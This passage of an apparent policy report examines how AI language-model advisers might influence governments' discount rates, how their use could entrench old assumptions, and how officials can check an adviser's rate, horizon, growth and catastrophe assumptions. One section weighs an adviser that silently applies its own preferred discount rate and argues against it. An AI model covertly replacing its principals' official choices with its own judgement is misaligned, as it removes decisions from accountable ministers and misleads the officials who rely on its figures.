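1. The model scores the voter's welfare from 0 to 100 after a "yes" vote and after a "no" vote, for each of six five-year periods.
2. The researchers multiply each period's score by αᵗ, where t runs from 0 to 5 and α is between 0 and 1.
3. They add up the results and cast the vote with the higher total.

With α at 1, all 30 years count equally. An α of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 2% a year, and an α of 0.5 to about 15%. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 80, and "no" at 60 throughout. With α at 1, "yes" has the higher total, 380 to 360. With α at 0.5, "no" does, 118 to 96.

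Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default position on every policy, with no voter in the prompt. On 15 contested topics, where experts have no settled view, they counted how often the votes matched that default:

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Trustee votes that match it, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
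| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Telling the models to weigh the long term brought their votes closer to their own defaults. For example, support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92% of the delegate votes. The shift was greatest for voters whose profiles described them as Republican or low-income.

On five topics with a strong expert consensus, long-term weighting also moved votes towards the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit of the trustee approach, but every model's default already agreed with the experts on these topics, so their design cannot distinguish better judgement from the same pull towards the default.

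In this experiment the researchers controlled the discounting completely, but the models' leanings still affected the results through the welfare scores. The same could happen in a policy appraisal. An official can fix the discount rate at 3%, or at zero, and an AI adviser will still influence the result if it estimates who gains and when. A lower rate increases that influence because it gives more weight to distant effects, which are the hardest to check. But the experiment does not show how models treat later generations, since its "long term" is 30 years in the life of one voter.

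### Does standard practice carry over into the advice?

If models learn standard practice in training, AI advisers might inherit its pure time preference, short time horizons and indifference to human extinction. The evidence differs for each.

None of these studies measured δ, the rate of pure time preference. Models plausibly reproduce it without any argument, because a model that repeats either of the UK's headline rates repeats the 0.5% included in it, and at that rate welfare a century away counts for about 39% less. But models have also learned from philosophers who think δ should be zero, and many models express more concern for the environment than the average German does. The most likely result may be inconsistent advice, in which a model rejects pure time preference when asked about ethics but applies it when asked for a present value. A researcher could easily test this by putting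 both questions to the same model.

The time horizons that models choose for themselves are untested. *From Delegates to Trustees* set the horizon at 30 years. A model asked to draft an impact assessment for a regulation would probably stop at ten years, because most published UK examples do, and so miss most of the value of a permanent benefit. Models have also erred in the opposite direction. In the deadline experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, many picked payments that would arrive too late to count.

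The closest evidence on extinction is the charity choices in *Story Imprinting*, which show only that one model from 2025 usually preferred to help people alive today. Many thoughtful people share that preference, and it is compatible with wanting to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone now living. Anthropic's wish to avoid irrecoverable mistakes suggests that at least one developer is training against indifference to extinction.

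A model's opinions may matter less here than the method it follows. If a model appraises a treaty that lowers the yearly risk of extinction and applies the official discount factors correctly, it will record no benefit from the longer expected future, just as a human analyst would. This would be true even if the model cared a great deal about extinction, in whatever sense a model cares about anything. Nobody seems to have tested a current model on such a task to see whether the reduced risk appears anywhere in the figures or the accompanying text.

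## Would AI advisers make it harder to change how governments value the future?

A model that repeats the assumptions in old appraisals has little effect if one analyst uses it and a colleague corrects her. The effect could be much larger if whole governments drafted their advice with a few such models and later models learned from the drafts.

### Where governments use language models

HM Treasury, which sets the UK's discount rate, has an internal tool called HMT-GPT for its ministers, special advisers and officials. HM Treasury (2026) told Parliament in June that the tool runs on Claude and ChatGPT. Staff also have Microsoft's Copilot, but may not use consumer chatbots for official business. A second chatbot, HERMeS, answers questions using the department's own documents, according to HM Treasury's transparency record, *HMT: HERMeS*.

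The Incubator for AI, a UK government team, has built more specialised tools. Consult sorts the public's responses to consultations into themes, Parlex searches parliamentary debates, and Scout looks for risks in the documents of major projects. Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that 10 departments have used Consult in 38 consultations, and sets out a plan to offer it to every central department from 2027.

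Officials check the output themselves. More than 221,000 civil servants took part in training that covered drafting advice with AI between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Departments must also commit to publishing a transparency record before they receive money for certain tools. But the same department acknowledged in *Government Departments* (2026) that nobody keeps a central count of the tools in use.

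The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and one staff member concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the US Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

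American rules also face checks from outside the agency. Agencies must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and disclose the studies behind it, and courts can strike down arbitrary rules. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) notes that some advocates want agencies to use AI for cost-benefit analysis too, which the group opposes.

Australia's Department of Finance lets staff use AI to support policy analysis and draft documents, according to a statement in a collection by ANU Cybernetics. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced rules that require each use of AI in the Australian government to have a named accountable officer and an entry in an internal register. In Europe, more than 10,000 staff can use language models through a platform that the European Commission's research centre has run since 2023, according to *The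 Proof Is in the Eating*.

None of these accounts mentions discount rates, and most use still seems to be modest. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 UK managers by the FDA, a civil service union. Nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative tasks. If AI advisers do affect how governments value the future, most of that effect has yet to happen.

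### How entrenchment could happen

The argument for entrenchment runs as follows:

1. Many departments consult a few similar models.
2. Officials accept the assumptions in the models' drafts.
3. Governments publish the resulting analyses, and later models learn from them.
4. Because nobody stated the assumptions, nobody argues about them.

A few companies supply most of the tools. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance on big tech* (2025) found that Consult and Parlex ran on OpenAI's models. Redbox, an earlier assistant for UK officials, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two tools the Australian Treasury endorses are both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, according to AOFM, the agency that manages Australia's government debt.

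Using models from several suppliers may not help much, because the models tend to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If an official asks one model to check another's appraisal, the second could therefore miss what the first left out.

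However, the implied discount rates in EconEvals varied widely between models, so departments with different AI suppliers could get quite different advice where no official rate applies.

### Do people defer to AI advice?

Experiments on whether people defer to AI advice give mixed results. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people an answer from ChatGPT arguing for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked for their own view. The advice shifted people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but about four in five thought they would have reached the same view without it. Choosing a rate of pure time preference (δ) also involves a moral judgement, and most officials have probably thought about it less than about the ethics of killing, so AI advice may influence them too.

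Drafting with a model can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 1,506 people on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved towards it. The researchers biased the assistant deliberately, and the participants were not officials defending a recommendation to a minister.

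Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave people a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and this held for 1,345 civil servants. Those civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them warier than usual.

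Officials may defer to an AI adviser about as much as they do to a human one, which is a lot, since few officials recalculate a colleague's discount factors. The difference is that a department's human advisers do not all give the same advice, and they can usually explain where a number came from.

Checking also takes time, and departments adopt these tools to save time. Skerry argues that properly verifying an AI-drafted record, including finding what it left out, would probably take longer than having experts compile it. If so, an agency under pressure to work faster has a reason to check less.

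UK officials spent a median of 23 seconds per response reviewing Consult's themes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*. Manual analysis takes nearly 90 seconds per response, based on the Incubator for AI's figures of 75,000 working days for 23 million responses. Reviewers may have been quick because Consult rarely made mistakes, and the incubator says that it consistently matched human performance. But they may also have been quick because agreeing is easier than rereading, and the median time doesn't show which.

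The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* identifies a problem that would develop more slowly. Junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which language models do well. If models take over that work, fewer officials will learn enough to question a draft. An economist who has never built an appraisal may not notice that a draft counts benefits for only ten years.

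### Can a model's advice become its successor's training text?

Conversations with official tools probably won't be used directly to train later models. HM Treasury says it has configured its approved tools so that departmental data does not train publicly available models. But governments publish many finished appraisals and regulations, and developers can train on those.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on text from Wikipedia, trained its successor on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and after several rounds the text was nonsense. The result seems to imply that minority views about discounting would be among the first to disappear if models were repeatedly trained on their own output.

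However, that experiment replaced the original text at every round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models stay roughly stable if developers add generated text to the original instead of replacing it. Published appraisals accumulate in the same way, and older work such as Ramsey's 1928 paper will remain available as new text is added.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, is the closest test of whether AI entrenches beliefs. They proposed that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the reinforced version, which narrows the range of opinion. Their simulations with language models produced this effect. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but other things may have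 changed at the same time, such as who was using ChatGPT and for what. Nobody has shown this loop in government.

Simple arithmetic shows what such a loop would need. Suppose that a government changes its discount rate after 23 years, and that a model with no other instructions uses whichever rate is more common in the appraisals it has read. In a share s of new appraisals, someone supplies the new rate. The rest use the model's old one. If departments now publish k times as many appraisals a year as before, the new rate becomes the more common one after

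t = 23 / (k × (2s − 1)) years

| Share of new appraisals in which someone supplies the new rate | Same number of appraisals each year | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 29 years | 6 years |
| 75% | 46 years | 9 years |
| 50% or less | Never | Never |

If AI lets departments write more appraisals, the extra appraisals will speed the move to the new discount rate when most officials specify it, but will reinforce the old rate when most leave the choice to the model.

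Real models do more than count examples. They can learn from a single announcement that the rate has changed, and many can look up the current guidance. The calculation therefore fits the headline rate less well than it fits habits that governments don't announce, such as leaving extinction risk out of appraisals. That habit has no official number for a model to look up and no date on which it ends.

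### Assumptions that nobody states

The Institute for Government's main worry is that a first draft can implicitly favour some political principles over others. An official who misses this may give a minister advice that conflicts with the minister's own views. A low weight on the future is easy to miss because it can affect which options a draft includes even when no discount rate appears. For example, a model might list five options for managing a coastline and leave out moving the town inland, because the costs fall early and most of the benefits come after 2080.

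Analysts can also make an important choice without realising it. In September 2026 Turobov and Coyle, in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reported using AI to read 63 United Nations documents in four different ways. They found no technical test for deciding which way officials should use. The choice involves trading off speed, cost, depth and oversight, and affects what evidence a government sees.

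Critics usually attack a policy's stated reasons. An American regulation comes with a preamble explaining the agency's reasoning. One attendee at the Department of Transportation's demonstration recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad" that Gemini could produce. If an agency chooses a 7% discount rate and then has a model write the paragraph defending it, the public will read a fluent justification that may have played no part in the decision.

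The real reason may be hard to trace. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, told Bowie that governments must be able to explain how they reached a decision, and that generative AI makes this much harder to guarantee. Newhouse (2026) reported the same concern about US agencies in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

### The COBRA default

Software could have a discount rate built in long before language models existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's CO-Benefits Risk Assessment tool, COBRA, is an ordinary program that estimates the health and economic benefits of cleaner air. It discounts later benefits at 2%, the rate in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, unless the user enters a different rate.

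President Trump revoked that version on 31 January 2025. The agency did not revise the tool's question-and-answer page to tell staff to use 3% and 7% until 30 September, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors US government websites. EDGI reported that nearly ten months after the order, the software still used 2% by default. Staff had to enter the other rates by hand while the agency updated it.

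A benefit of $1 million in ten years has a present value of $820,000 at 2%, $744,000 at 3% and $508,000 at 7%. Anyone who forgot to change the setting from 2% would have valued the benefit 61% higher than at 7%. Software keeps its default rate until its developers change it, and in this case the delay favoured later generations because the old default gave more weight to the future than the new policy did.

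COBRA also shows that a default has limited power, since the agency got round the setting by editing one web page. The rate is a visible number, so staff could change it and outsiders could notice. A language model has no such setting. The weight it gives the future may appear as a figure in a spreadsheet, or only in which options it recommends.

The UK removed one possible source of old default rates before its discount rate changed. govdiff (2026), a site that records changes to UK government web pages, shows that the Treasury removed the discount rate tables from its appraisal templates on 5 February 2026. Departments that download the current template cannot pick up an outdated table from it, though those that reuse a copy saved in 2025 still can.

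### Reasons to expect little entrenchment

Governments set their discount rates in written guidance, and the people who write it do not take the rate from departmental drafts. Freeman and Groom based the UK's new rate on growth data, bond yields and a survey, and ministers then decided whether to accept it. President Trump restored the 2003 rates of 3% and 7% with one clause of an executive order. The official rates would have changed on the same day even if every AI model had recommended 2%.

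Models also follow instructions about the rate, as EconEvals showed. A department can put the current rate into the standing instructions of an internal tool such as HMT-GPT, so that it applies to every user's questions. Dependence on a few models could then speed up a change in the rate, because correcting one set of instructions is much easier than finding every old spreadsheet in Whitehall.

The models also change. The UK rolled out Redbox to more than 6,000 users and retired it in 2025, when departments adopted Copilot and Gemini. The government pays for the models behind its tools by usage, which lets it switch. In its *AI assistant* trial, Defra, the UK's environment department, is testing a platform that swaps between suppliers. Newer models can also have quite different defaults. The implied discount rates of Google's and Anthropic's models have shifted in opposite directions, and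 these shifts look too erratic to lock anything in. But a new model that learned from the same appraisals as the old one may still share its tendencies.

AI makes it easier to revise old analyses, such as by redoing a hundred business cases under a new discount rate, or extending a ten-year appraisal to sixty years and estimating the additional benefits. Those tasks once took analysts weeks, which gave departments an excuse for not doing them. Recalculating a single result at several rates was already easy. Anyone with a spreadsheet could change the rate in one cell, and US agencies have reported results at both 3% and 7% for most of the past two decades.

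Finally, governments were already so slow to change how they value the future that only a very conservative AI adviser would make them slower. The UK's 3.5% rate lasted from 2003 to 2026, and its growth term was based on figures from the second half of the twentieth century. In the US, Circular A-4 went twenty years without revision. The UK's revision left pure time preference at 0.5%.

Human advisers leave assumptions unstated too. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" invent a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement in the morning. She blames most policy failures on nobody having asked the awkward questions. An official working overnight can at least get a list of such questions from a language model, although its value depends on the model not having the same blind spots as the people in the room.

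These objections are convincing for the official discount rate, which has an author, a publication date and a written definition, but they are much weaker for the rest of a policy analysis. No guidance lists every option worth considering, every effect worth counting or every argument a minister ought to hear. A chatbot asked for a quick view of a policy may give one that includes no discount rate. Entrenchment is most likely in this informal advice, where a leaning towards the present could persist because nobody recognises it as a choice.

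### Conditions that would change the risk

Entrenchment depends most on whether someone supplies the assumptions or leaves them to the model. Large economics departments will probably supply them. A small council or charity with no economist is more likely to accept what a model gives it, and may use a free chatbot without standing instructions. Entrenchment could therefore be worse in small organisations than in the Treasury, even though the Treasury's decisions matter more.

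AI advisers could also leave reviewers with less independent evidence. Freeman and Groom compared their estimate of the UK rate with bond yields, their survey of experts and other countries' guidance. Bond yields do not depend on a language model's answers. But if the experts drafted their answers with the same few models that foreign officials had used to write their guidance, the survey and the guidance could agree without independently confirming the rate. A future review might then find a consensus around 3% partly because the models were repeating the previous one.

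Regular reviews reduce the risk because they force someone to defend the rate whether or not anyone has complained about it. The UK now plans one every five years. If that schedule holds, an outdated rate should stay in use for about five years instead of twenty-three, provided that reviewers re-examine δ as well as updating the growth forecast.

Switching suppliers helps only if the models differ in how they value the future. Jack Perschke, the founder of an AI company, told Bowie that departments should be able to swap models according to cost and performance. Neither criterion measures whether a model undervalues the future. A department could switch every year to the cheapest model that wrote a good business case and still get advice based on the same assumptions.

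## How should an AI adviser handle the discount rate, and how can an official check it?

An official cannot see how a language model weighs the future, but she can decide what it should do with the discount rate and then check whether it did so. Take a flood barrier that costs £1,000 million now and prevents an average of £40 million of damage a year for 100 years. If r is the discount rate and T is the number of years the analysis counts, the present value of the benefits, in millions of pounds, is

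PV = 40 × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r

| Flat discount rate | Present value of 100 years of benefits | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £4,000 million | +£3,000 million |
| 1.4% | £2,146 million | +£1,146 million |
| 3% | £1,264 million | +£264 million |
| 3.5% | £1,106 million | +£106 million |
| 5.5% | £724 million | −£276 million |
| 7% | £571 million | −£429 million |

The barrier breaks even at a discount rate of about 3.9%, but many projects are far less sensitive to the rate. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* describes a policy that costs £100 a year for five years and returns £100 a year for 15. By a rough calculation, it returns about £2.80 per £1 of cost at 1.4% and £2.30 at 5%, so almost any adviser would recommend it.

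### Applying the official rate

The simplest adviser would apply the Treasury's 3% and recommend building the barrier. Departments would then get comparable answers, and ministers would decide how public spending weighs the future. Freeman and Groom make a similar argument about human analysts in *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The basic rate should be the same for every project, so the Treasury is better placed to choose it than someone appraising just one of them.

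If the adviser doesn't state the discount rate, the official cannot tell whether it used 3% or the outdated 3.5%, because the recommendation is the same either way. Stating the rate and its source takes one sentence. That sentence can go in a footnote if ministers want short advice, which is the only real argument for leaving it out.

An adviser that uses the official rate will repeat any error in it, even if it states the rate. The Biden White House gave the example of the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. Girls receive it at about age 10, and the cancers it prevents would mostly appear around 40 years later. The White House valued the average benefit at that point at about $4,500 per person. This is worth about $2,040 today at 2%, but only about $300 at the 7% rate in the older US guidance. An adviser that reported "$300, using the official 7% rate" would have followed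 the guidance and disclosed the rate, but a reader might still not have realised how much the rate mattered. Adding the break-even rate would help. For the barrier, the adviser could write that it used 3% and that the project passes at any rate below about 3.9%.

### Several rates, or effects by year

Showing results at several discount rates also shows how much a conclusion depends on the rate. The White House calculated that a year of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, costs the federal government about $1,700 per child. Those children later earn more, pay more tax and use fewer government services. At a rate of 2% or 3%, the government gets its money back, but at 7% it doesn't. Someone who saw only one of these results would not know that another of the government's official rates reversed it.

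The UK's old test with δ set to zero gives a similar comparison. Under the schedules in HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance, the barrier's benefits are worth £1,155 million with pure time preference and £1,322 million without it. The Treasury described this kind of difference, here £167 million, as an estimate of the wealth transfer due to pure time preference.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Sense and Sensitivity*, argue against reporting several net present values, which they call an almost universal practice. Freeman and Groom, who co-wrote that paper, give three main reasons in their annexes:

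- A present value is already an average over the possible outcomes, so doubt about future growth belongs inside the calculation.
- Nobody has a rule for what to do when the results disagree.
- Decision-makers may count risk twice, once in the discount rate and again when they react to the worst result.

They looked for evidence that the practice improves decisions and found none, which is part of why they want the UK to drop it.

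The first reason applies only to uncertainty that analysts can express as probabilities. Freeman and Groom accept that averaging cannot resolve a disagreement about δ, and they want the Treasury to settle it. But a minister can accept the Treasury's choice and still want to know when a decision depends on it. Freeman and Groom also find sensitivity tests useful during the analysis, to identify which assumptions matter most and deserve better estimates. An AI adviser could run these tests on every draft with almost no extra work.

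A range of rates gives the adviser a new way to influence the decision, because it has to choose the range. The barrier looks worth building at 1.4%, 3% and 3.5%, but doubtful at 3%, 5.5% and 7%. A break-even rate avoids this choice, although the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees warned in 1974 against giving such figures without explaining how to use them. The official can compare the break-even rate with the range that Freeman and Groom consider plausible for an ordinary UK project, about 1% to 4.1%. The barrier's costs exceed its benefits only near the top of that range.

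The adviser could also list the undiscounted effects by year, as Freeman and Groom recommend for projects that span generations. For the barrier, the list would show a cost of £1,000 million in 2026 and a benefit of £40 million a year from 2027 to 2126. Three fifths of the benefit arrives after 2066, when many of the people who paid will be dead. *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023) similarly suggested that analysts of US regulations treat future generations as a separate group when reporting who gains and who loses.

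The list alone isn't enough to decide whether to build. Readers may also add it up to £4,000 million, which treats an extra pound as worth as much to people in 2126, who will probably be richer, as to people today. The list is therefore most useful beside a present value.

### The adviser's own moral judgement

An adviser could instead use the rate it judges morally right. The best case for this starts from the argument that the welfare of later people matters as much as that of people alive today, and that later people cannot vote or lobby. The Treasury's February guidance cited the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference was not ethically defensible for large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

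However, a δ of zero does not imply a discount rate of zero. Removing the UK's 0.5 points of pure time preference from the 3% rate leaves 2.5%, at which the barrier's benefits are worth £1,465 million. A rate of zero also removes the allowances for growth and risk, which raises the benefits to £4,000 million. An adviser that set the whole rate to zero because it rejected pure time preference would overstate the benefits nearly threefold.

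Winter and colleagues argued for a zero rate in the narrower case of irreversible harm. The argument from investment returns does not apply to an extinct species or an exhausted mineral. They also cited an objection by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell that a zero rate can lead governments to postpone protection. Suppose a safety budget earns 3% a year, the cost of saving a life stays the same, and a life saved next year counts as much as one saved now. Waiting another year would then always save 3% more lives, so the government would never spend the money.

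### Deciding under moral uncertainty

The adviser might not be sure which rate is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which moral view is correct even when the facts are known. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning by language models in several languages, lists five ways to handle it, which can give different advice about the barrier. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that the right rate is 5.5%, a 30% chance that it is 3% and a 20% chance that it is 1.4%.

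| Approach | Advice on the barrier |
|---|---|
| Commit to the most defensible view | Depends on the view: reject at 5.5%, build at 3% or 1.4% |
| Compare several views without combining them | No single answer: two favour building and one opposes it |
| Follow the most probable view | Reject, because 5.5% is the most probable |
| Maximise expected value | Build, because the average present value is £1,170 million |
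| Choose the least harmful outcome | Depends on how the adviser measures harm |

The last row depends on the baseline. If doing nothing counts as zero, building is the riskier choice because it could lose £276 million. If the adviser counts missed benefits as a harm, doing nothing is worse because it could forgo £1,146 million. Someone has to choose the method and the baseline as well as the probabilities.

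*Accounting for Context* (2026) uses the weight on each moral theory to represent the share of a group that supports it. For discount rates, this would mean surveying citizens or experts, which would leave out everyone born after 2026. The paper also proposes changing the weights to suit the context. Theories that judge actions by their consequences may deserve less weight when distant consequences are very uncertain, as with a century of flood damage.

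In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the people who must approve a system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects, choose and rank its moral theories. They can rank several equally if they are unsure. The system uses a lower-ranked theory only when the higher-ranked ones do not settle the choice. If a government ranked its official discount rate first and equal treatment of generations second, the second would hardly ever matter, because two options rarely have exactly the same present value. Ranking both first would better reflect doubt about which should take priority, but the adviser would again have a conflict to resolve.

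### Who may choose the rate

An adviser can use these methods to act on its doubts, but they don't settle whether it has the authority to do so. Ministers answer to voters for the discount rate, MPs can question them about it, and the next government can change it. An adviser that applied a zero rate without saying so would take that decision away from ministers in every department that used it. An official who read that the barrier was worth £4,000 million might not realise that there was a choice of rate to dispute.

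A model that replaces the official discount rate with its own may not always choose a lower one. Implied discount rates already vary widely between models, and developers can change a model's preferences through training. Someone who thinks the right rate is zero might welcome a model that applies it without disclosing it, but would have to consider whether they would also accept a hidden rate of 7%.

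A more serious objection is that elections cannot justify discounting the welfare of people who have no vote. This may limit what governments are entitled to do, but it does not give a software company the authority to set the rate, since future people did not choose the company either. Advocates for future people can make their case openly. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommended a δ of zero and a single lower rate for all projects. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5% but cut the headline rate for other reasons. CETEx can argue for its proposal publicly again at the next five-yearly review.

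An adviser can follow the official rate and still point out its faults. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the guidance treats value for money as a balanced judgement that no single headline figure determines. Decision-makers should also consider risk and effects that analysts cannot price. An adviser could therefore report £1,264 million for the barrier, note that pure time preference reduces the figure by about £200 million, and explain why many philosophers object to such discounting, so that the minister can decide whether the objection matters.

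For projects with an official discount rate, the best option is for the adviser to apply that rate, state it, give the break-even rate and, for long projects, list the undiscounted effects by year. The adviser should explain any moral objections in the text rather than adjust the calculation for them.

Some decisions have no clear official rate. HM Treasury warned in its February guidance that the standard approach may not suit aid projects, because growth and catastrophic risk differ between countries. An adviser appraising a flood barrier in Bangladesh for the UK government should ask which rate to use. If it must proceed without an answer, it should label its rate as an assumption.

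### Checking the rate and the edition

For the barrier, the official should check the rate and its source, the horizon, the growth assumptions, the treatment of catastrophes, and whether rewording the request changes the advice. She should ask for a spreadsheet with one row per year so she can recalculate the total without relying on the model.

The adviser should name the rate and the edition of the guidance it comes from, and the official should check the rate in that edition. HM Treasury withdraws previous editions, but the 2003 and 2022 versions remain on the National Archives website. Other official pages can also mislead. *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, UK guidance for flood schemes, cites the 2018 Green Book and gives a standard rate of 3.5%, with 1.5% for risks to life and health. A model searching for the discount rate for flood projects could reasonably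 use that page.

The UK government uses different discount rates for other purposes. Freeman and Groom list 1.7% above inflation for public service pensions and 0.5% for personal injury compensation. The barrier's benefits would be worth £1,917 million at the first rate and £3,142 million at the second. An adviser to a US agency would need to use both 3% and 7%, which give opposite answers for this barrier.

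The official should also look for two common mistakes in how the adviser applies the rate:

- **Adding inflation.** Adding 2% for inflation raises the 3% rate to 5% and cuts the benefits to £794 million, so the barrier fails.
- **Ignoring the declining schedule.** Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended, the benefits are worth £1,329 million, compared with £1,264 million at a flat 3%.

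### Checking the horizon

The horizon can reverse the decision as easily as the rate can:

| Years counted | Present value at 3% | Present value at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £341 million | £333 million |
| 30 | £784 million | £736 million |
| 60 | £1,107 million | £998 million |
| 100 | £1,264 million | £1,106 million |

An adviser could reach any of these figures by using a standard UK horizon. It might use 60 years if it treats the barrier as new infrastructure, or 30 if it treats the work as refurbishing an old sea wall. At a 3% discount rate, the barrier needs about 47 years of benefits to cover its cost. With a 60-year horizon and a flat 3.5% rate, its benefits fall £2 million short of its cost.

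A shorter horizon is harmless if the analyst adds the value of the barrier's later benefits. At 3%, the benefits after year 30 are worth £480 million today. The official should therefore ask what the adviser assumes happens in the first year it leaves out. Winter and colleagues wanted US guidance to set a minimum horizon, partly because people tend to underestimate unlikely disasters and distant harms when they decide for themselves what to include.

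### Checking growth

The discount rate includes a growth forecast, and the benefit estimates may include another. Floods do more damage in a richer country, so an adviser may reasonably assume that the flood barrier's yearly benefit will grow. The two forecasts must agree. Freeman and Groom found that some departments already assume growth in benefits that does not match the growth forecast in the discount rate.

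Suppose the adviser expects AI to raise growth in consumption per person from 1.5% to 5% a year. With μ at 1.25, this raises the growth part of the Ramsey rule, μg, from 1.875% to 6.25%, and the discount rate from 3% to about 7.4%. The table shows what happens if the adviser changes only one side. Where benefits grow, they start at £40 million in the first year.

| Growth of the yearly benefit | Growth assumed in the rate | Discount rate | Present value |
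|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 3% | £1,264 million |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 3% | £2,052 million |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3% | £11,685 million |
| None | 5% | 7.4% | £542 million |
| 5% | 5% | 7.4% | £1,504 million |
| None | None | 1.1% | £2,394 million |

Assuming fast growth when estimating the benefits but not when setting the discount rate makes the barrier look more than seven times as valuable as it does in the consistent calculation. The reverse error makes the barrier fail the cost-benefit test. Damage doesn't have to grow exactly as fast as the economy, since people may move away from the coast, but the adviser should explain any difference.

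The last row covers an economy that stops growing. The IFoA asked for such a test on every project, but Freeman and Groom rejected it along with the other discount rate tests. An official can still use it to find out how much the case for the barrier depends on future people being richer.

### Checking catastrophes

The average of £40 million a year may leave out the worst floods. Suppose a surge that happens once in 1,000 years on average would cause £20 billion of damage, and the barrier would stop it. Including this surge raises the average yearly benefit by £20 million, to £60 million. The barrier then passes even at 5.5%, with benefits worth £1,086 million. An adviser that estimated damage from 50 years of flood records would probably miss such a surge, because there is a 95% chance that none occurred in that time. The official should ask how large the biggest flood in the estimate is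 and what probability the adviser gave it.

She should also check that the adviser has not counted risk twice. The 3% rate already includes 1 percentage point for risk. If the adviser adds another point because sea levels are uncertain, the benefits fall to £980 million and the barrier no longer passes the cost-benefit test. Uncertainty about sea levels may favour building, since the barrier is worth most if the sea rises quickly.

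For some disasters, nobody can give a sensible probability. Freeman and Groom consider discounting useless in such cases, and give extreme climate change and catastrophic disruption from AI as examples. They mention the alternative of choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest, but call such methods complex and largely untested. They also warn that officials too often call a probability unknowable when it is merely hard to estimate.

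If the harm would be irreversible, they prefer real options analysis, which values the ability to change a decision later. The adviser could compare the full barrier with a lower one whose foundations are strong enough for the government to raise it later. An official who asks only whether to build the full barrier may never see that option. If a policy reduces the risk of human extinction, she should check that the analysis counts this reduction as a separate benefit, because the official discount factors do not reflect it.

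### Rewording the request

The last check is to ask the same question in different ways. The official should start a new conversation each time, keep every figure the same and change one thing:

1. Describe the project once as protection for future generations and once as a construction scheme.
2. Say that the request comes from a finance ministry, then from an environment ministry.
3. Reverse the order of the options.
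4. Ask for the spreadsheet before the recommendation, then after it.

The official should record the rate, the horizon, the effects included and the recommendation. If she specified the rate and horizon, the present value should not change with the wording. If the recommendation changes while the present value stays the same, the wording has influenced the adviser's judgement. If she left out the rate, the spread of answers shows how much the adviser's default rate varies. The second variation, which names a professional role, is worth including because naming one shifted models' environmental attitudes in earlier tests.

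An official should send the same request many times. If an adviser uses a 30-year horizon in one answer out of ten, a single request has a 10% chance of revealing it. Ten requests raise the chance to 65%, and twenty raise it to 88%. The official can automate the requests and should run them again whenever the supplier changes the model.
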